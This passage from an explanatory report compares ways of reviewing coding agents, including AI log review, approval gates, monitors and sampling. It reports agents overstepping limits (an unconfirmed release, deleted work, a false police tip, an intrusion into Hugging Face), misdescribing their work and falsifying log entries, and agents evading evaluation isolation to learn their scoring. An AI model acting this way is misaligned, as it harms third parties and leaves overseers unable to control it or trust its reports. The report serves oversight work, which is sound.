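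The reviewers with Messages found more of the reference faults while writing fewer comments, so the gain did not come from writing more. The paper's counts for the six combinations add up to 1,945 candidate comments from the diff-only reviewers, 1,994 from those with the map and 1,890 from those with Messages.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Even the best method, the map, missed most of the reference comments, including some that the diff-only reviewers found. Across the six combinations, the map matched 574 of 1,764 possible comments and the diff matched 428. Together they matched 714, or about 40%. Running both would find more than running either one once, although a second run of either method might also add some comments.

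The reference comments are uncertain. The procedure's high match with human comments, about 81% on average, is weak evidence that they are right, because the merged version of those pull requests came after the human review, and many of the later changes were probably responses to it. A DeepSWE reference solution is not a response to the agent's code, which may solve the task in a different and equally valid way. GPT-5.6 Sol may have treated some of those differences as faults.

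GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the reference comments, did the reviews and decided which comments matched. A fault that this model tends to miss would be absent from both the reference list and the reviews. This probably affects the absolute figures more than the differences between methods, because every method was scored against the same list.

From the diff alone, GPT-5.6 Sol found about 16% of the reference faults in its own code, compared with 24% to 28% in code by the other models. The map added only five comments on that code in one review program and three in the other. The remaining faults may have been harder to find, since GPT-5.6 Sol's code received the fewest reference comments. Or a model may tend to accept its own assumptions when it reviews code it wrote. The study can't separate these explanations because it tested no other model as a reviewer. Either would be a concern for a vendor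 that uses one strong model to write and review code.

Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. They argue, correctly, that a comment missing from the reference list could still be valid, but a team has to spend time on every comment it receives. They cite a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, an AI review service. Some of the rejected comments were correct but repetitive or outside the scope of the change.

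*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tests AI critiques of logs more directly. AI judges flagged errors in the steps of customer-service and data-science agents, and three experienced data scientists assessed each flag. The data scientists agreed with the strongest judge on where the error was about 88% of the time, but with its explanation only 65% of the time. So it makes sense for a human reviewer to open the step an AI reviewer flags, but to work out the problem independently.

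Those judges were open-weight models, and the vendors' current models may do better. Only 40 of the 225 trajectories involved coding. The data scientists checked only what the judges had flagged, so the study does not show how many errors the judges missed. People are an imperfect standard too, since participants in the web-agent experiments missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

### LEDGER's links from claims to evidence

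An AI can also organize the log so that a person can check a particular claim without reading all of it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that runs alongside an agent and turns its session into a graph with three layers. The bottom layer holds the original records, such as messages, tool calls and results. The middle layer groups related records into evidence nodes, such as a command and its output. The top layer groups these nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting the code, editing it or validating the result.

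Labeled links connect the nodes. A link can show that a command produced a file, that a test checked an edit, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer starts from a claim in the completion report and follows the links back to the records.

In the invoice example, the claim "all tests pass" should link to the run of 18 tests, and that run should link to the first edit to `money.py`. The second edit should have no link to any test, so the reviewer would see that it was untested without comparing times in the log.

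Kim and colleagues tried something similar on NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. They asked Codex, running GPT-5.5, to add a function that finds a short path through a given series of points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how the library's existing functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In the diff, all of this appears as one function, and the agent mentioned one passing run in its final message. The graph showed the run that checked the main behavior separately from the later run that checked the safeguard.

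Ordinary software extracts the bottom layer, but an AI model creates the nodes and links above it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these may be incomplete or wrong, or may change if the model rebuilds the graph. A missing link could mean that the agent never tested an edit, or that the model failed to connect the edit to its test. The tool keeps the original records visible so a reviewer can find out which.

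The paper describes two sessions and does not measure the graph's accuracy or whether people find more errors with it. The prototype relies on records that Codex saves as it works. To use it with a background agent, a team would need comparable records from the vendor.

### Passing code from a poor process

Logs can also be reviewed automatically without a language model. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Podivilov and colleagues' system of the same name) uses fixed rules to look for weak work in sessions whose code passes its tests. The rules label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, taking earlier steps into account. For example, reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterward.

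The software then merges several successful sessions on the same task into a graph of known ways to solve it. It compares a new session with this graph and gives it a score out of 100. The score depends mainly on how much of a known solution path the session covers, how orderly its steps are and whether it includes every stage of the work. Passing sessions that score below 47 are "Lucky Passes".

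Of 1,136 passing sessions, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes, 785 were "Solid" and 229 were "Ideal". The sessions came from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running eight models on 47 tasks. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, both now old models.

The largest category was brute force, with 42 sessions in which the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. In 41 sessions the fix was incomplete, but the tests were too weak to reveal it. In 19 the agent made a small change without verifying it, and in 5 it explored at great length. The other 15 took an unusual but valid approach, so they probably don't belong in a count of poor processes. Without them, the share falls to 9.4%.

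The incomplete fixes are the most worrying for someone deciding whether to merge the code. An agent that succeeds by brute force may waste a lot of time and still produce a good patch. Skipped verification is hard to judge with a fixed rule, since it could be overconfidence or a reasonable choice for a simple fix. Claude Opus 4.6 produced an unusually large share of these short, unverified passes, which helps explain its Lucky Pass rate of 18.7%. The study's main results are about how the agents worked and don't show that Lucky Passes contain more hidden bugs.

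A team could still use a low score to decide which logs to read first. But the method needs several successful sessions on the same task, and a reviewer of an ordinary pull request has only one. The reviewer can count some of the underlying signs from a single log, such as repeated failed attempts or no test after the last edit.

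## Reviewing afterwards compared with watching live

A reviewer who opens a finished session can reject the code, but cannot recall an email the agent sent or restore a table it deleted from a database with no backup. Someone watching live has a chance to stop such an action before it takes effect. They can also correct a mistake before the agent builds on it, and answer questions that an unattended agent would settle by guessing.

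Watching an agent live doesn't guarantee that a person can stop a mistake. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, stepping in helps only if users have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. Time is often the main constraint. A command that deletes a table can finish in under a second, before the watcher has read it in the log. Watching works better for slow or repeated actions, such as a script that emails customers one by one. To stop a fast action, the system has to pause before running the command while a person or a program decides whether to allow it.

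### Controls in the four products

As before, "not described" does not mean that the control is missing.

| | Before the work | During the work | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copilot cloud agent** | Firewall and setup steps | Messages, applied after the current tool call | Ends the run; pushed commits remain |
| **Devin** | Not described | Messages; takeover of the editor, terminal and browser | Lets the user take over, then resume |
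| **Jules** | Approval of the plan, by the user or automatically | Messages | No method in the API |
| **Codex cloud** | Internet access and allowed domains | Not described | Not described |

Steering is useful for changing Copilot's approach during a task. GitHub gives the example of telling Copilot to use an existing error-handling class instead of writing new code in several places. Each message uses paid credits, and steering does not work with other companies' coding agents on GitHub. If a command is already doing damage, the stop button should be the better choice, because it ends the GitHub Actions run without waiting for the command to finish. Neither control undoes what the agent has already done. Colleagues can read a shared session but cannot steer it, so a colleague who spots a problem has to contact the person who started the task.

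Devin gives the watcher more direct control. After stopping the session, the user can edit the code, run commands and test the program on Devin's machine, or get Devin past a login step it can't complete alone. According to Devin's documentation, users should make sure Devin has paused before they take over, since both could otherwise change the same files, and should tell it what they changed when they resume. That message also helps later reviewers tell the user's edits from Devin's. Asking questions in a side chat doesn't stop the main session.

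The main checkpoint in Jules is plan approval, which comes before any code changes. Google's API reference lists methods for approving a plan and sending a message but none for stopping a session, though the web page may offer controls that the API lacks. Automatic approval removes the checkpoint and leaves only a record of a plan that perhaps nobody read. Even when someone reviews the plan carefully, Jules may run a command half an hour later that the plan didn't include.

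When Codex launched, users made their main decision after it had finished the work. Codex runs offline by default, which limits irreversible actions whether or not anyone is watching.

### Why waiting is often enough

Most of what a background agent does is easy to discard. The agent works in a sandbox and a person has to merge its changes, so a reviewer who dislikes the result can close the pull request and lose little more than the agent's running time.

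Both protections depend on how a team uses them. A sandbox no longer contains the agent's mistakes if it has internet access and a saved login to a customer database. The merge is a checkpoint only if the person merging has looked at the code, and the low rate of recorded reviews before Jules's code is merged suggests that many people may not have looked.

Limited attention is the strongest practical argument for reviewing afterwards. One person can start ten sessions in a few minutes but can't follow ten streams of commands at once. Unlike someone watching live, a reviewer with a finished log can also search it, go back to an early entry after finding a failed test, or ask a colleague for a second opinion. In the Thoughtworks session, the deletion of the Yarn files became interesting only after the tests had failed, so someone watching live would have had to remember it.

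### Why some errors cannot wait

Agents can act outside their sandbox, and some of those actions cannot be undone. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running, because checking outputs does not reliably catch errors and testing in advance cannot cover every sequence of actions.

Late correction also wastes work. If an agent misreads the request in the third minute of a ten-minute session, the user loses seven minutes of machine time. In a seven-hour session, the same mistake can waste a working day, and the user may have to separate good changes from bad ones. Giving a short answer to a question in the third minute would have taken much less time.

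Much of the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues explains why ordinary watching is a poor answer to the problem it raises. Agents produce steps faster than people can assess them, and users who approve one request after another stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on an older finding that human operators lose the skill and awareness needed to take over as an automated system does more of the work. A developer who has watched many uneventful sessions is probably less alert during the next one.

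### What watchers catch in experiments

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies for supervising agents that operate websites and programs on a person's behalf, with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how they divided decisions between person and agent, and in how closely the person stayed involved.

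The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies, but when a problematic action occurred and was visible, those strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as strongly. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure.

This suggests that settling a coding agent's plan first is better than relying on someone to catch errors midway, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from web tasks. Chen and colleagues also found in interviews that whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell that a moment called for judgment. That can be hard to tell from a coding log, where `./reset_demo.sh` looks as routine as the commands around it, even if it is about to empty a shared table.

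*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that exposed agents to 16 kinds of deceptive web design, such as consent boxes ticked in advance. Human supervisors could watch the agent, override it and let it resume. Live supervision helped the agents avoid more of the traps, but some still worked, and the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load rose. A person concentrating on the agent's next click may not notice the rest of the page.

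People can also miss a fault while actively checking an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Watching live gives a person more opportunities to run the right test, but doesn't help them work out which test that is.

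### Corrections in 20,574 coding sessions

A much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined what developers objected to in ordinary work. It combined 14,789 sessions exported with SpecStory and 5,785 from SWE-chat, covering 1,639 repositories. All took place in a code editor or a terminal, usually with the developer taking part. The study used GPT-5.4 to look for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

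| Cost of the episode | Share |
|---|---|
| Developer's effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| None, or impossible to tell | 0.99% |

On these figures, most errors could have waited for a later review. In most of the 11 exceptions, the agent overstepped an explicit limit. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. Nine of the 11 errors damaged the state of the project as a whole or something outside it, so the diff might have looked normal.

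The count of 11 is rough, because the model's severity labels matched the experts' on only 64% of the 100 episodes that Tang and colleagues compared. The developers' presence may also have kept the count low. Tang and colleagues warn that developers were catching problems before they spread, and that this protection is unlikely to last as agents take on longer work in the background. In terminal sessions, where developers tend to hand over broader tasks, 7.82% of episodes with damage already affected outside systems, compared with 1.60% in editors.

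Only 9.33% of the study's episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. These figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves, because the study counted an episode only if the developer had objected. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistake first would usually not appear in the data.

The kinds of error matter more for choosing when to review. In 26.95% of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something open. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages. The developer could have corrected this in seconds if the agent had spelled it out in a plan. Plan approval would help less with the largest group, the 38.33% of episodes in which the agent broke an explicit instruction, because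 an agent can agree to a limit in its plan and ignore it later. In 22.58% of episodes, the agent described its own work inaccurately, which is a problem for anyone who reviews afterwards by reading the completion report.

### Two incidents of 2026

Both incidents happened in AI companies' own testing, not in any of the four coding products. This section includes them because the companies have published dates, so readers can consider what a faster review would have achieved.

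On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action and describes their real-world impact so far as minimal.

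Only a control that acted before the form went out, such as a block on submitting forms to real sites, would have prevented the false tip. A review the next morning would still have let Anthropic warn the police on 19 July, before detectives could spend much time on it. It might also have led the company to change its testing sooner. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic eventually responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Doing that in July would have protected other websites for the rest of the summer.

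The other case was far larger. During cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI in July, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. OpenAI started investigating on 19 July after an automatic security alert, and connected its agents to the intrusion the next day, nine days after it began.

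Retrospective review of earlier sessions could have changed much more here, because the July agents were not the first to behave this way. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. If someone had worked out in June what the records meant and told those leaders, OpenAI could have kept the evaluations closed until it had contained the agents properly, which could have prevented the later break-in. The review would have helped only if its findings reached someone with the authority to stop the tests.

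Afterwards, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher reconstructed what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the communication and about 700 in the attack. They also found that the agents did this mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, which a person watching one screen in July could hardly have seen.

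The reconstruction also shows the limits of working from records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that people did not catch for some time. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened.

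METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases it found were small, obvious trials. Still, a log deserves more trust than an agent's report only if the agent can't alter what gets logged. A company that depends on later review should therefore keep its logs, and the software that writes them, where the agent can't access them.

### An illustration: ten sessions and one costly action

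In this invented example, a developer whose time costs $100 an hour starts ten 30-minute sessions. A full review of a finished session takes 12 minutes, a quick check takes three, and a decision on a risky action takes two.

| Approach | Calculation | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Watch each session live, one after another | 10 × 30 | 300 min |
| Review every session afterwards | 10 × 12 | 120 min |
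| Review every session, and approve five risky actions | 120 + 5 × 2 | 130 min |
| Check every session quickly, and review three in full | 10 × 3 + 3 × 12 | 66 min |

The developer could also watch all ten sessions at once and finish in half an hour, but each would get about three minutes of attention.

In one session, the agent changes a setting on the company's live billing service. The service immediately emails a batch of wrong invoices, which costs $500 in refunds and apologies. It then keeps sending wrong invoices until someone corrects the setting. If the immediate harm is $F$, the further cost per hour is $r$ and the delay in hours is $d$, the loss is

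$$L(d) = F + r\,d$$

With $F = 500$ and $r = 100$, the loss depends on the delay as follows:

| When someone acts | Delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, by refusing approval | None | $0 |
| During the session, after seeing the change | 6 minutes | $510 |
| At a prompt review | 1 hour | $600 |
| The next morning | 16 hours | $2,100 |
| A week later | 168 hours | $17,300 |

Watching live takes 180 minutes longer than reviewing afterwards, which adds $300 to the cost. If the action occurs, watching live saves $1,590 compared with a review the next morning, so it pays for itself only if the chance of such an action in the ten sessions is above about 19%. Compared with a review within the hour, it saves $90, which is less than the added cost even if the action is certain. Requiring approval for risky actions adds about $17 of the developer's time and can prevent the whole loss.

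The value of prompt review depends on $r$, the rate at which the harm grows. If $r$ is large, each hour of delay adds substantially to the loss, so prompt review is very valuable. A single message that can't be unsent has an $r$ of zero, and the loss is the same whether someone reviews the log after six minutes or a week. The false police tip was closer to this second case.

The rate of irreversible damage is uncertain, but the Tang study gives a starting point. It recorded eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions, which is about a 0.5% chance of an episode in every ten sessions if each occurred in a different session. At that rate, watching all ten live would be worth the extra $300 only if it prevented a loss over about $56,000, or twice that if the watcher caught half of such actions. Approval would be worth its $17 if it prevented a loss over roughly $3,100. Background agents could have a higher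 rate because nobody is there to object, or a lower one because many work offline.

### Approval before risky actions

Approval does well in the illustration because the agent asks only five times. If it asked 200 times, answering would take the developer nearly seven hours, and they would soon stop reading the requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that too many requests can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many harmless requests to hide a dangerous one. The paper also questions whether an objective list of risky actions exists. For example, running the tests is normally harmless, but not if the project's settings point them at the customers' database.

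A workable rule is for the agent to ask before taking actions that reach outside the sandbox or that nobody can easily undo, such as a release, a payment or a change to a shared database. This rule would have covered the unauthorized release in the Tang study. Some tools already let users sort actions this way. Claude Code, for example, has separate lists for actions to allow, refuse or ask about, according to the software blogger Changkun (2026). Changkun also describes an experiment in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points, rather than only once at the end, cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The work probably took less time because errors were corrected before the agent had built on them.

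With background work, the user may be asleep when an approval request arrives. If the agent treats silence as consent, the approval is worthless. If it waits, a 30-minute task can take all night. It is often simpler to give the agent no access to the live service and have a person carry out the risky step after the review.

### Automatic monitors with human review

A program can check every tool call before it runs, without getting tired. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for the company's own tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who then reviews the stopped session without having to decide within seconds. Blocking the action first is safer than sending an alert that arrives after the action, as OpenAI's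 did in July.

Rare events make such monitors hard to tune. If one caught all 11 of the hard-to-reverse episodes in the Tang study but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, it would raise about 206 false alarms, and only one alert in 20 would be real. If each alert ended the task, developers would lose a lot of legitimate work and might switch the monitor off. Pausing the session for a quick human decision would be less disruptive, at least for actions that can safely wait.

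A monitor can also miss behavior that its designers did not foresee, and later review can correct that. After the July incident, OpenAI searched its old training and evaluation records and used what it learned to make its monitors better at catching the same behavior. Anthropic blocked actions live and also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of finished evaluations. Those monitors found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but they did find faulty sandbox settings that models had used. A team with coding agents could do the same on a small scale by adding a rule to block each kind of bad action it finds in its logs.

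### Sampling finished sessions

When a team has too many sessions to review them all in full, it can read a random sample. In the illustration, fully reviewing three of the ten sessions gives a 30% chance of including the one with the billing error, so sampling is a poor way to catch a single costly action. It is better at finding faults that recur. If the same fault appears in one session every day and the team reviews three of that day's ten, it will reach an affected session after about $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ days on average, though the reviewer may not recognize the fault.

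The sample can favor sessions that are more likely to have problems. In the Tang study, 51.9% of sessions that followed one with a visible problem in the same repository also had a problem, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without one. The difference may arise because some developers complain more often than others, but a recent problem is still an easy way to choose which log to read next. A team could review every session that used the internet or a shared service, add those that follow a known error, and pick a few of the rest at random to find problems that the other criteria miss.
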